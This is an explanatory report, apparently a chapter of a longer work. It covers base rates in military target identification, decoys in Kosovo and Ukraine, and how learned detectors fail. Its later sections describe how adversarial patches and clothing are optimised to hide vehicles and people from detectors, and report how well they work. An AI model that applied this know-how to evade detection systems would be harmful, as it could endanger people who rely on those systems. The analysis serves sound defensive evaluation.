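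*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when targets appeared on about half the trials with their performance when targets appeared on 1 to 30 percent. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, raising their threshold by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The direction of the effect is secure, but its size may be exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

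Raising the threshold when targets are rare can be rational. With the bell-shaped scores from the first section and a sensitivity of 2, an observer who minimizes total errors would miss 16 percent of targets when half the objects are targets, and 54 percent when a tenth are. But missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag, and under the cost-weighted rule that difference should offset some or all of the rise in the threshold.

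Attention may also matter. Searchers look at fewer objects when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Inattention alone should make sensitivity fall along with prevalence, but Caruso and colleagues found no consistent fall.

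Expertise gives little protection against the low-prevalence effect. Radiologists and airport screeners show it too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

Most of these experiments used letters, everyday objects, medical images or X-rays of baggage, so their numbers do not transfer directly to a radar screen. The baggage studies do involve weapons, but *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* is an even closer match, since it concerns people looking for explosive hazards in a simulated rescue. It distinguishes between expectations that people form through experience and those they get from instructions. The *Stark*'s crew had conflicting expectations from these two sources. The briefing had warned of indiscriminate attack, but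 Iraqi aircraft flew over American ships every day without attacking.

In the meta-analysis, thresholds rose more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Without feedback, the shift can reverse in tasks where people sort objects into categories. As real examples become rarer, people widen the category to include objects they would once have rejected. An analyst who seldom learns whether a suspect was really an enemy could similarly begin to see threats in ordinary behaviour, though these laboratory tasks are very different from analysing drone video.

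### Which base rate applies?

The ratio for a whole war may be the wrong one for a ship's crew to use. The figure of nine missiles among 41,000 sorties covers a month of operations, but a crew has to judge one object at one moment, perhaps minutes after an attack has begun. Every object belongs to many classes, each with its own base rate, and the most relevant class may have too few past cases to estimate one. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

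The objection is sound, but base rates are still useful, because moving to a narrower class is itself an application of Bayes' rule. Suppose that one in 1,000 aircraft approaching a ship is hostile on a quiet day, and that a battle makes a hostile approach 50 times more likely while friendly and civil traffic stays the same. The chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile rises to about 5 percent. The table shows how the probability changes when the crew adds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, which an unanswered warning might provide.

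| How the crew counts the battle | Chance that the aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|
| Quiet day, no battle | 2% |
| Battle, counted once | 50% |
| Battle, counted twice | 98% |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make. A crew that already expects an attack because of the battle may treat the aircraft's arrival during the battle as further evidence of one. The crew can legitimately use the battle to change the reference class, but it must not count the battle again as evidence.

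The example also depends on other traffic continuing. A battle brings more attackers into the air but doesn't necessarily ground airliners, and Flight 655 took off during one.

Sometimes no single base rate is defensible. *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), a reply to Koehler, criticised him for not distinguishing between being required to adopt a base rate as one's probability and being permitted to, and for overlooking cases in which the probability is indeterminate. Even then, if a shot is justified under every plausible base rate, it doesn't matter which one the crew uses, but if only the highest base rate of hostiles would justify it, the crew has a reason to seek more evidence while there is time.

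### What the crews got wrong

The crews in these incidents mostly relied on expectations that were too strong or came from the wrong reference class, rather than ignoring base rates.

The *Vincennes* crew expected an attack, with some reason. Fogarty's report for the U.S. Department of Defense records that Iranian F-14s had flown from Bandar Abbas in the preceding days and that another US ship had warned one away on 2 July. But it also notes that American and Muslim holidays "inevitably" brought intelligence warnings of Iranian operations, so a warning on any particular holiday was weak evidence that an attack was coming. The crew gave too much weight to the fighters that flew from Bandar Abbas and too little to the airliners that used the same runway.

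The F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 and the *Gettysburg*'s crew in 2024 made a more extreme error, because they believed that no friendly aircraft were there. If the odds that an object is friendly are zero, the likelihood ratio required by the cost-weighted rule is also zero. Almost any evidence is then enough to fire, and even a good identification procedure has little effect on the decision.

Base-rate neglect fits the Patriot crews better. They treated the computer's missile label as close to certain, though the sky was full of friendly jets. But the Army had not told them how often the software misclassified aircraft, so they lacked one of the numbers they needed. Planners had expected heavy missile attacks, and so had in effect chosen the wrong reference class before the crews arrived. We infer all of this from what people did, because investigators did not ask the crews for probabilities,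 as a laboratory study would.

### Moving a classifier to a different sky

A learned classifier also has a built-in base rate, usually the share of each class in its training data. Suppose engineers train one on equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft and calibrate its scores, so that 99 percent of the objects scored 0.99 are missiles. They then use it where there are nine missiles for every 41,000 friendly flights. If missiles and aircraft look the same as they did in training, only about 2 percent of the objects scored 0.99 will now be missiles.

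| Score after balanced training | Actual chance of a missile |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 18% |
| 0.9999 | 69% |

The correction is simple if both base rates are known. It converts the score to odds, then multiplies them by the new odds of a hostile object divided by the odds in the training data. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives this adjustment for medical tests. Because it shifts the log-odds of every score by the same amount, the ranking of objects stays the same, and the classifier gets no better at separating friends from enemies. The correction only makes the scores reflect the new base rate, and a threshold chosen on the old scores has to change with them.

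Engineers seldom know the new base rate, so they have to estimate it. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses a sample of cases with known outcomes and shifts the scores until their average matches the share of positive cases in the sample. This can work in a clinic, but in the Iraqi example, a sample of 1,000 flights would have about an 80 percent chance of containing no missiles. If it contained none, the method would push every score towards zero.

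Other methods, such as those in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), estimate the new base rate from the classifier's own outputs. These estimates are also fragile when targets are rare. A classifier that caught all nine missiles and wrongly flagged 1 percent of friendly flights would raise 419 alarms. If its engineers believed it wrongly flagged only 0.9 percent, they would attribute the extra alarms to real missiles and estimate about 50 missiles instead of nine.

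The methods also depend on good calibration. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes that a common estimation procedure may not arrive at the true base rate if the original scores are miscalibrated. If the classifier gives an object a zero probability of being hostile, the correction cannot raise it, because zero times anything is zero.

Checking calibration at such extremes takes a lot of data. To show with 95 percent confidence that a classifier's false-hostile rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent friendly examples without a single error. In a test with only 300 friendly aircraft, a classifier with a false-hostile rate of 1 in 1,000 would make no errors about three times in four, even though only 18 percent of its "hostile" classifications would be correct in the Iraqi example.

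All these corrections assume that only the proportions have changed. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), which concerns loan defaults, treats a changed base rate as one possible cause of bad scores and tests for it before drawing conclusions. Air defence needs the same caution, because if friendly jets in a war fly steep descents that were missing from the training data, correcting the base rate will not help the classifier recognise them.

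The base rate can also change within minutes. A correction fitted during a quiet week would still lower every score when the first real attack began, so the classifier could repeat the *Stark*'s mistake. The software could instead report the strength of the evidence separately, as a likelihood ratio, and let commanders set and revise the base rate. They would have to judge which reference class applied and could be wrong, but others on the watch could see the assumption and challenge it.

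## How have armed forces made their enemies misidentify targets?

An army that knows which cues its enemy uses to identify targets can hide or copy those cues. Armies were deceiving human observers this way long before machine classifiers existed.

Hiding makes a real target harder to recognise and so produces missed threats. Decoys look like targets and produce false hostiles. An army can also use false signals, disguise or captured codes to make the enemy think it has met a friend, a civilian or a unit that isn't there.

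### Hiding, decoys and false identities

Armed forces can hide with little special equipment. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, Yugoslav troops kept their armour under trees and in villages. *Disjointed War*, a study by the research organisation RAND, reports that NATO pilots often could not identify a target even when reconnaissance showed that Yugoslav forces were almost certainly in the area.

DW's *War and the long tradition of deception* describes a simple decoy from the American Civil War, the "Quaker gun", which was a log that Confederate troops painted black to look like a cannon. At Centreville, Virginia, rows of these logs made a line of fortifications look heavily defended.

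A false signal can reveal information as well as conceal it. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls making a fake radio call near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, in January 2025. His unit did not know who held a trench, so he pretended to be in it and called for help, knowing the Russians were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out of a bunker to check the trench, and from this his unit learned that the Russians held it.

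The evidence for disguise in that war is weaker because it comes from only one side. *Боец Тюкала* (Кошеленко, 2026), an article in a Russian state newspaper, relays a Russian officer's claim that Russian identification procedures exposed Ukrainian saboteurs wearing Russian uniforms.

In the occupied Netherlands, German intelligence used captured codes to deceive the British. In March 1942 it caught a British-trained agent, Huub Lauwers, and made him transmit to London in his own code. Lauwers left out the security check that would have shown he was free. His superiors ignored the omission and kept sending agents, and the Germans captured about 50 of them.

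### Counting tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to make its forces leave Kosovo. Pilots generally flew at medium altitude to avoid ground fire, and cloud covered at least half the sky 72 percent of the time. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) describes using binoculars to search for tanks from an A-10 attack aircraft and seeing more and more decoys as the war went on.

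Afterwards, the two sides published very different figures for Yugoslav losses. The figures in the table come from Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), which defends NATO's count, and from a British government answer to Parliament in Hansard (2000).

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
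| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Wrecks in NATO's ground survey | 26 | 12 or 18 | 20 |
| Serbian army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |

In May 2000 *Newsweek* obtained a draft of the ground survey and reported that NATO had destroyed only 14 tanks. Comparing that with NATO's 93 is misleading, because NATO's figure includes self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. The survey also found 12 of those, so the comparable figure is 26. Even then, the 26 are all wrecks, while NATO's figure covers every vehicle it believed it had hit, including any that the Yugoslavs could repair.

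Pilots claimed 181 hits on tanks and self-propelled guns. The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* reports that NATO's reviewers matched 26 of these claims to wrecks and accepted another 67 on other evidence. They ruled out 19 as duplicates and nine as hits on decoys, and could not settle the remaining 60.

At least nine of the 181 claims, or 5 percent, involved decoys. The true share could be higher, because Haun writes that a target that disappeared when struck was probably a decoy, so an accurate bomb could destroy the evidence. If all 60 unsettled claims also involved decoys, the share would be 38 percent. The 5 percent minimum alone hardly fits the popular story that the Serbs fooled NATO with plywood.

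The argument over the other 67 continued through the summer of 2000. Stephen Aubin pointed out in *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (Air Force Magazine, 2000) that the surveyors reached some sites three months after the strike and counted only what remained. NATO's reviewers had also used satellite images, cockpit video and interviews, and had required at least one source besides the pilot's report.

John Barry of *Newsweek* replied in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000) that 55 percent of the accepted strikes had only one such source. In just over four in ten of those, the source was a flash detected by a satellite. By Barry's figures, more than a fifth of all accepted strikes were supported only by a pilot's report and a flash. A bomb flashes whether it hits a tank, a decoy or an empty field, so the flash has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and adds almost nothing to the pilot's report. Aubin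 answered that the second source in these cases had been strong enough to remove all doubt, but he did not address the flashes.

They also disagreed about whether the Yugoslavs had removed damaged vehicles. *True Blue* says the Yugoslavs used about a hundred heavy transporters for the withdrawal, and Aubin cited video of some of them hauling equipment under tarpaulins. Barry replied that the survey team had looked for drag marks and debris and found neither. *Disjointed War* mostly agrees with Barry, since towing wrecks under air attack would have been dangerous and the army had few heavy transporters. Haun's experience partly supports Aubin, because witnesses at one of his strike sites told him in 2010 that the Serbs or NATO's peacekeepers had towed away some of the damaged vehicles.

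Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations don't settle how many tanks it lost. They show its tanks falling by nine, from 1,025 to 1,016, over the year of the war, but NATO's surveyors had found 14 destroyed tanks and a Serbian general had admitted to losing 13. Either the declarations are wrong or the army replaced some of its losses.

NATO probably destroyed not many more than 26 tanks and self-propelled guns and damaged an unknown number of others. Two hundred analysts worked on the question for nine weeks after the war. During the war, pilots had no reliable way to learn whether one bomb had hit a tank before deciding where to aim the next.

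### Decoys in Ukraine

Much of the evidence from Ukraine comes from officials, soldiers and decoy makers, who have reasons to exaggerate. The best-supported case concerns HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. In 2022 a Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that replicas of it had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks (Ukrinform, *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*). An American diplomat said that Russia had claimed to have disabled more launchers than the United States had sent, while the Pentagon said that all 16 still worked (Army Recognition, *Ukrainian army reactivates World War 2 trick to deceive Russian drones*). Some of the Russian claims could be propaganda, but others probably came from strikes on decoys.

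Russian video gives more direct evidence of individual decoys working. In June 2023 a clip appeared to show a drone destroying a Ukrainian tank. A Ukrainian soldier then filmed the burning wreckage, laughing that the Russians had hit his "wooden tank", according to the BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*. In January 2026 a Russian drone hit what looked like an F-16 at an air base about 200 km behind the front. Trench Art's *There Are A Bunch Of Fake F-16s Sitting Around In Ukraine* (2026) concluded from the drone's video that the jet was a dummy.

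Russia uses decoys too. Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, reports that China is supplying Russia with growing numbers of inflatable models to attract Ukrainian drones. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that Ukrainian drone crews have found dummy launchers in plain view near real equipment that was much better hidden.

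Russia's largest use of decoys is in the air. Since 2024 it has sent cheap unarmed drones alongside its armed Shaheds. The decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly enough to make a small foam or wooden drone look like a Shahed. Maurin cites reports that decoys made up about half of the swarms. "When it's in the sky, we can't tell what kind it is," a Ukrainian gunner says in ABC News' *Operation False Target*.

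These decoys work even when the gunners know about them, because if half the drones are armed and each armed one could destroy a building, it makes sense to shoot at all of them. The deceiver gains when the defender's shots cost more than the decoys. Maurin puts a decoy at under $10,000 and a Western interceptor missile at several hundred thousand dollars or more, so a $500,000 missile costs at least 50 times as much as the decoy it destroys. Ukraine responded with a cheaper interceptor, the $2,500 Sting drone, which can cost less than the decoy.

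### When the enemy can copy the cue

Suppose a classifier accepts 95 percent of real tanks. In peacetime, engineers test it on 100 tanks and 900 trucks, and it mistakes 2 percent of the trucks for tanks. The enemy then puts out 900 decoys, and the classifier mistakes 80 percent of them for tanks.

| Objects beside the 100 tanks | Wrongly accepted | Total reported as tanks | Real tanks among them | Likelihood ratio of a report |
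|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 trucks | 18 | 113 | 95 (84%) | 48 |
| 900 good decoys | 720 | 815 | 95 (12%) | 1.2 |
| 900 poor decoys | 180 | 275 | 95 (35%) | 4.8 |

With good decoys, the classifier still recognises real tanks just as well, but its reports are little better than random picks. An object picked at random would be a real tank 10 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for an object the classifier reports as a tank. An army that fired once at every reported tank would fire 815 shots, only 95 of them at real tanks.

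An enemy can use decoys to change the numbers that go into Bayes' rule. Building more decoys lowers the base rate of real tanks, and building better ones lowers the likelihood ratio. A ratio measured in peacetime tests describes only the objects tested, so relying on it leads to overconfidence once someone has a reason to copy the features the classifier looks for.

The same thing can happen to any visible cue. In late 2025 observers first saw a Shahed carrying an air-to-air missile, which can threaten the aircraft that hunt these drones. A visible missile was then good evidence of that danger. Russia later began fitting dummy missiles, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*, and a Ukrainian specialist said that defenders now needed a way to tell real missiles from dummies.

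Defenders can catch up by studying the decoys they recover. Maurin expects a system trained on confirmed examples of a decoy to recognise it, so a new decoy would have an advantage only briefly. He says he has not observed the effect on automated classifiers, and he founded a company that develops decoys. Learned models also have weaknesses that human observers lack. For example, they can be fooled by changes to an image that people barely notice.

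### Wasted shots and misdirected ones

Firing at a plywood tank uses up a weapon. Haun defends how NATO pilots handled decoys, arguing that because targets were rare and bombs plentiful, it was better to hit everything than to let a real tank escape. A firing rule that weighs the harm from each kind of error supports him, as long as there are no people inside the lookalikes.

In Kosovo, Haun saw Serbian troops take civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules barred its pilots from attacking, and drive them from village to village to expel the inhabitants. On 8 April a radar aircraft reported a convoy of 50 vehicles to him, but he found that it was carrying refugees. In another attack, on the road between Djakovica and Dečani, NATO aircraft killed 73 civilians. Disguise may not have caused that mistake, but soldiers who travel in civilian cars give pilots a reason to suspect every civilian column.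 Similarly, troops who expect enemies to wear their uniform have a reason to suspect soldiers on their own side.

Whether the law of war permits a trick depends on what the trick exploits. The main text, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, permits ruses, including camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It forbids perfidy, which means killing, wounding or capturing an enemy by leading him to believe that the law protects someone and then betraying that belief. Pretending to surrender in order to shoot is perfidy, and so is attacking while posing as a civilian or a medic.

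Maurin's radio call was a ruse, because soldiers calling for help from a trench are still lawful targets. Enemy uniforms fall under a separate rule, because a soldier wearing one isn't claiming legal protection. The Protocol forbids wearing them during attacks or to shield military operations. Hiding from aircraft in a civilian car may not strictly be perfidy if nobody uses the disguise to attack, but it exposes other drivers to the same danger.

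Anyone with paint can copy a red cross, so the emblem is useful only while both sides mostly respect it. If an army has 20 ambulances marked with the emblem and paints it on five ammunition trucks as well, an enemy that decides to fire on all the marked vehicles will destroy four ambulances for every truck.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that the abuse of protected emblems, though illegal, does not cancel the duty to protect civilians. It reports that the US Defense Department does not specifically require targeting software to recognise aid workers, and it proposes pass-or-fail tests that software would fail if it recommended a strike on anything bearing a protected emblem. A dishonest enemy could exploit such a fixed rule, but it would still be a sensible default, because a commander with other evidence of abuse could examine the case, whereas software that ignores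 the emblem gives ambulances no protection.

### Which cues are still costly to fake?

A cue remains useful for identifying targets when copying it takes more resources than the deception is worth to the enemy. Shape is too easy to copy. Heat was once more reliable, but a manufacturer interviewed by Forces News builds a heat source into his inflatable vehicles. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* reports that modern decoys also copy radar and electronic signatures.

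Weight is harder to fake, because a tank of 40 tonnes or more leaves ruts that an inflatable decoy cannot. But the ruts may remain after the tank has left. On 12 May 1999 Haun saw earth banks and muddy tracks leading to a large barn in a village where intelligence had reported tanks. He marked the barn with two bombs, and Turkish jets bombed it too. The barn had held a tractor, a car and 60 sheep. Haun counted the strike as a success until he visited in 2010, when the owner's family told him that tanks had made the tracks but had left the day before the attack.

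An army needs soldiers to make a decoy move like real equipment over time. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* reports that Ukrainian crews stay near their dummy Patriot batteries, move the fake launchers around and tend to them after a strike. The crews can copy even a daily routine this way, but only by working beside something they want the enemy to attack, which limits how many such decoys an army can run. An observer also needs time to see a routine, and an air defence crew with a minute to decide does not have that time.

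Cryptographic replies are the hardest to forge. An enemy who guesses among Mode 4's 16 reply delays has a 1 in 16 chance of answering a single query correctly. If each query calls for a fresh delay, four correct guesses in a row would happen about once in 65,000 attempts. An enemy who steals the key or a working transponder doesn't have to guess, which is one reason armed forces change keys often.

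Encrypted identification queries protect friendly forces from their own side, but they do little to expose decoys, because neither a real enemy tank nor an inflatable one will reply.

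## How do learned classifiers fail when someone tries to fool them?

A plywood tank fools both people and software because it looks like a tank. Learned classifiers can also fail on pictures that no person would get wrong. A person looking down at a car with a patterned sheet on its roof still sees a car, but the right pattern can make software miss it almost completely.

### What a classifier learns

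A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, combines them using millions of adjustable weights, and produces a score for each class. During training, a program compares these scores with the correct labels, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many thousands of images. An object detector learns the same way but also draws a box around each object it finds. Each box has a confidence score from 0 to 1, and users commonly discard boxes that score below 0.5.

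Nothing in this process defines a car, so the classifier can reduce its error by using any feature that predicts the label in the training images, whether the feature belongs to the car or to its surroundings. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in those images but isn't part of the object. If most cars in a set of aerial photographs are on asphalt, asphalt becomes evidence for "car".

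Aerial detectors seem to depend on an object's surroundings. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, digitally added patterns to aerial photographs. Patterns placed only on the ground around a car cut the detector's confidence by 86 percent on average, compared with 73 percent for a pattern on the roof. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained a car detector partly on images in which they had blacked out everything except the cars. This raised its average confidence from 0.25 to 0.59 when cars carried roof patterns designed to defeat it. It also made the detector report many cars that weren't there, until the researchers mixed ordinary images back into the training.

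An object's surroundings can be legitimate evidence of what it is. For example, an aircraft on a civil air route is more likely to be an airliner. But relying on surroundings becomes a weakness when an opponent can easily change them. Parts of the object itself can be harder to disguise. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that a vehicle's tyres, which the camouflage left uncovered, remained strong cues for detectors.

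### Shifted data, altered inputs and unknown objects

Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it processes in use, can occur without an opponent. The 2025 camouflage study also tested YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018, on an ordinary vehicle in simulation. Average precision, a standard score, reaches 100 percent only if the detector finds every object and ranks no false detection above a real one. YOLOv3 scored 98 percent at ground level and 96 percent from 30 degrees above the horizontal, but only 45 percent from 60 degrees. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, argues that battlefields will always vary more than the data used to build and check a system.

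An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. To produce one, the attacker leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and adjusts the input step by step to increase its error. To make a pattern that still works when printed, the attacker repeats this under simulated changes of light, size and angle. Early work altered digital images directly, and by 2017 researchers had developed printed patches that worked. Some patterns hide an object, and others make a detector report one that isn't there.

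A classifier can also fail on an object that belongs to none of its classes. Suppose its only classes are tanks, missile launchers and artillery guns, and the object is an ambulance. Many classifiers turn raw scores into percentages by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the ambulance scores 1 as a tank, 4 as a missile launcher and 0 as an artillery gun, the classifier labels it a missile launcher with 94 percent confidence. Because the percentages must add up to 100, they show only which class fits best, not whether any class fits well.

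An article in Just Security argues that military training data appear to leave out protected emblems and aid agencies' logos, or to treat them as background. Like soldiers, aid workers travel in convoys and armoured vehicles and use radios heavily, so software trained only on military classes could easily mistake them for soldiers. The article infers this gap and does not document it for any particular system.

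Collecting more varied images helps with distribution shift, but if a classifier has no "ambulance" class, training it on more pictures of tanks won't add one. Adversarial examples are harder to deal with, because the attacker can study the improved classifier and design a new pattern.

### Two military tests

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force test that showed the effect of distribution shift. An experimental target-recognition program had worked well with a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time while estimating its own accuracy at 90 percent, and he blamed the training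 data.

Simpson gave only round figures. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so any of them might have caused the drop, though the simulated vehicle shows that a steep angle can be enough. The false confidence would have mattered more to an operator than the low accuracy. An operator who trusted the 90 percent figure would have expected one error in every ten classifications and got seven or eight. A rule that sent low-confidence cases to a person would have missed most of these errors.

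DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a robot to detect people approaching an infantry squad. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh, they acted as nontechnical opponents, trying to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded.

Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story that Phil Root, a DARPA official, recalls in a 2023 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others hid under a cardboard box, and Root remembered that "you could hear them giggling the whole time." Another walked holding a stripped fir tree in front of him.

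The training data showed people walking, so the Marines avoided looking like people walking. They deliberately created a distribution shift, within a day and without knowing anything about the robot's software. The story is an anecdote about eight people, some of whom worked in pairs. Even if all eight attempts had been independent, the result would be consistent with a detection rate of up to about 31 percent for such approaches. Scharre also said the test did not show what AI could do by 2023. Engineers could have added somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the next Marines could then have tried something else.

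### Printed patterns and altered clothing

In the most direct recent test on vehicles, Wang and colleagues fixed printed patterns to car roofs and filmed the cars from high above a street. A detector with no training on that street gave ordinary cars an average confidence of 0.83 and patterned cars 0.01. After training on 780 images of the street, it scored ordinary cars at 0.96 and patterned cars at 0.38, still below the usual threshold.

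The effect varied widely in an older outdoor experiment. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put patterns on three cars at two sites. On a sunny street, the detector's confidence score for a white car with a roof pattern fell to 29 percent of normal. In a sunny car park, the score for a white car fell to 75 percent of normal. Woo and Lee reprint these outdoor figures, so the two papers describe the same outdoor experiment.

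People can hide in a similar way. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made clothes that changed how the wearer looked to both an ordinary camera and a heat-sensing one. They photographed five volunteers wearing the clothes, indoors and outdoors, from every angle and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. They collected 5,220 pairs of images and tested several detectors, some of which combined images from both cameras.

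| Experiment | Measure | Ordinary | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, street, no local training | Average confidence | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Wang and colleagues, street, local training | Average confidence | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Du and colleagues, roof patterns outdoors | Confidence relative to the ordinary car | 100% | 20–75% |
| Woo and Lee, simulated patterns | Average precision | 56% | 4–11% |
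| Zhu and colleagues, clothing | People detected | 80–91% | 21–39% |

Covering part of an object can make it harder to recognise, whatever the pattern, so researchers also test random patterns. In Zhu's experiment, clothes with a random pattern made almost no difference, which means the specific design hid the wearers. Woo and Lee's results are less clear, because most of the drop in average precision came from having any pattern on the roof at all. A random pattern cut it from 56 to 20 percent, and the optimised patterns cut it further, to between 4 and 6 percent.

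### Where the effect fades

How well a printed pattern fools a detector depends on distance, angle and light. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), Zheng, Sun and colleagues photographed 30 printed patterns designed to hide people. Person-detection accuracy rose from 60 percent close up to 85 percent at nine metres. The patterns also worked less well in brighter light, and defences did worst when the camera viewed the pattern within 30 degrees of head-on. Angle also affects vehicle camouflage. According to *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), most earlier designs weakened sharply when the camera saw the vehicle from the side and near ground level.

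Patterns designed to fool detectors usually work less well in the real world than in simulation. Zhu's clothing defeated detectors in 99.6 percent of simulated attempts but 71 percent of real ones. The ground patterns that did best in Woo and Lee's simulation did worse than roof patterns in the 2021 outdoor test, probably because the spacing between car and pattern has to be right. Ground patterns are also of little use to a moving car.

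A detector that resists one attack outdoors may still fail against a better-prepared one. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes a test in which one detector gave an ordinary potted plant a confidence of 0.71. A pattern designed on a computer and then applied to the real scene lowered this only to 0.70, while a pattern designed in the physical setting from the start lowered it to 0.41.

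Keeping a detector secret provides only partial protection. Wang and colleagues designed a pattern against a detector that had not been trained on their street, then tested it in simulation on a version that had. Confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.36, so the extra training had left most of the weakness in place. The same pattern had much less effect on a small detector of a newer type, whose confidence fell from 0.66 to 0.55. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) and Zhu's study both found that patterns designed against several detectors at once also worked on detectors the attacker had never used. Patterns designed against a single detector were less reliable, and in Zhu's simulations one of them hid people from a different detector only 1 percent of the time.

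There is less evidence on full-size camouflaged vehicles than one might expect from the number of papers. *R-PGA* (2026) describes a physical test on a 1:24 scale toy car, and *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used printed models 18 centimetres long. There is even less public evidence about military targets. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of military object detection, calls for data sets that include physical patterns in realistic operations, and suggests starting with civilian data sets because military ones are hard to make.

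### Why average accuracy says little

Test accuracy is an average over the test images. It predicts how well a classifier will perform in use if the same kinds of images appear in the same proportions, but an opponent can change those proportions.

Suppose a test contains 990 ordinary vehicles and 10 with an unusual paint scheme. The detector misses 5 of the ordinary vehicles and 9 of the unusual ones, so its accuracy is 98.6 percent. If the enemy then paints every vehicle in the unusual scheme, the detector will find about one in ten. The test result was correct for the mix of vehicles in the test, but an enemy can change that mix.

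The relevant figure is the error on the worst inputs the opponent can produce:

average error = the mean of error(x) over the test images x

worst-case error = the mean, over the same images, of the largest error(x + δ) for any change δ the opponent can make

How a classifier fails depends on what the attacker can change. An opponent who can alter every pixel can cause worse errors than one who can only attach a sheet to a roof. Testers cannot try every possible change, so a cleverer attacker may find a worse error than any they found. Wang and colleagues' improved detector kept an average confidence of 0.62 against the first pattern they designed to defeat it. When they varied the method of attack, the best variant lowered confidence to 0.48, just under the usual threshold.

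Zheng and colleagues tested defences meant to find and remove a suspicious pattern before the detector processes the image. They used 13 kinds of attack on 11 detectors and recorded the worst result as well as the average. Without any defence, average precision for people was 31 percent.

| Defence | Average precision, mean | Average precision, worst combination of attack and detector |
|---|---|---|
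| NutNet | 77% | 56% |
| PAD | 76% | 41% |
| NAPGuard | 76% | 47% |
| LGS | 72% | 30% |
| Zmask | 57% | 6% |

The top three defences have almost the same mean scores. But if the enemy could find the worst combination for each defence, NutNet would score 15 points higher than PAD. Even these worst-case scores cover only the patterns in the test, and the researchers had not designed most of those patterns to beat the defences.

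A confidence score does not reveal the problem, because the attacker designed the pattern to change that score. On Wang's street, the untrained detector gave a patterned car about the same score as empty road. Lowering the threshold would not help much, since a threshold low enough to catch a score of 0.01 would also let through many false detections. Some weapon makers already allow for this weakness. One in Ukraine told Air Force Times in 2026 that autonomous targeting worked in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

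### Filters and adversarial training

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs a pattern to beat both the defence and the detector. Testing against this kind of attacker matters most, because an enemy may capture the equipment or see how it behaves.

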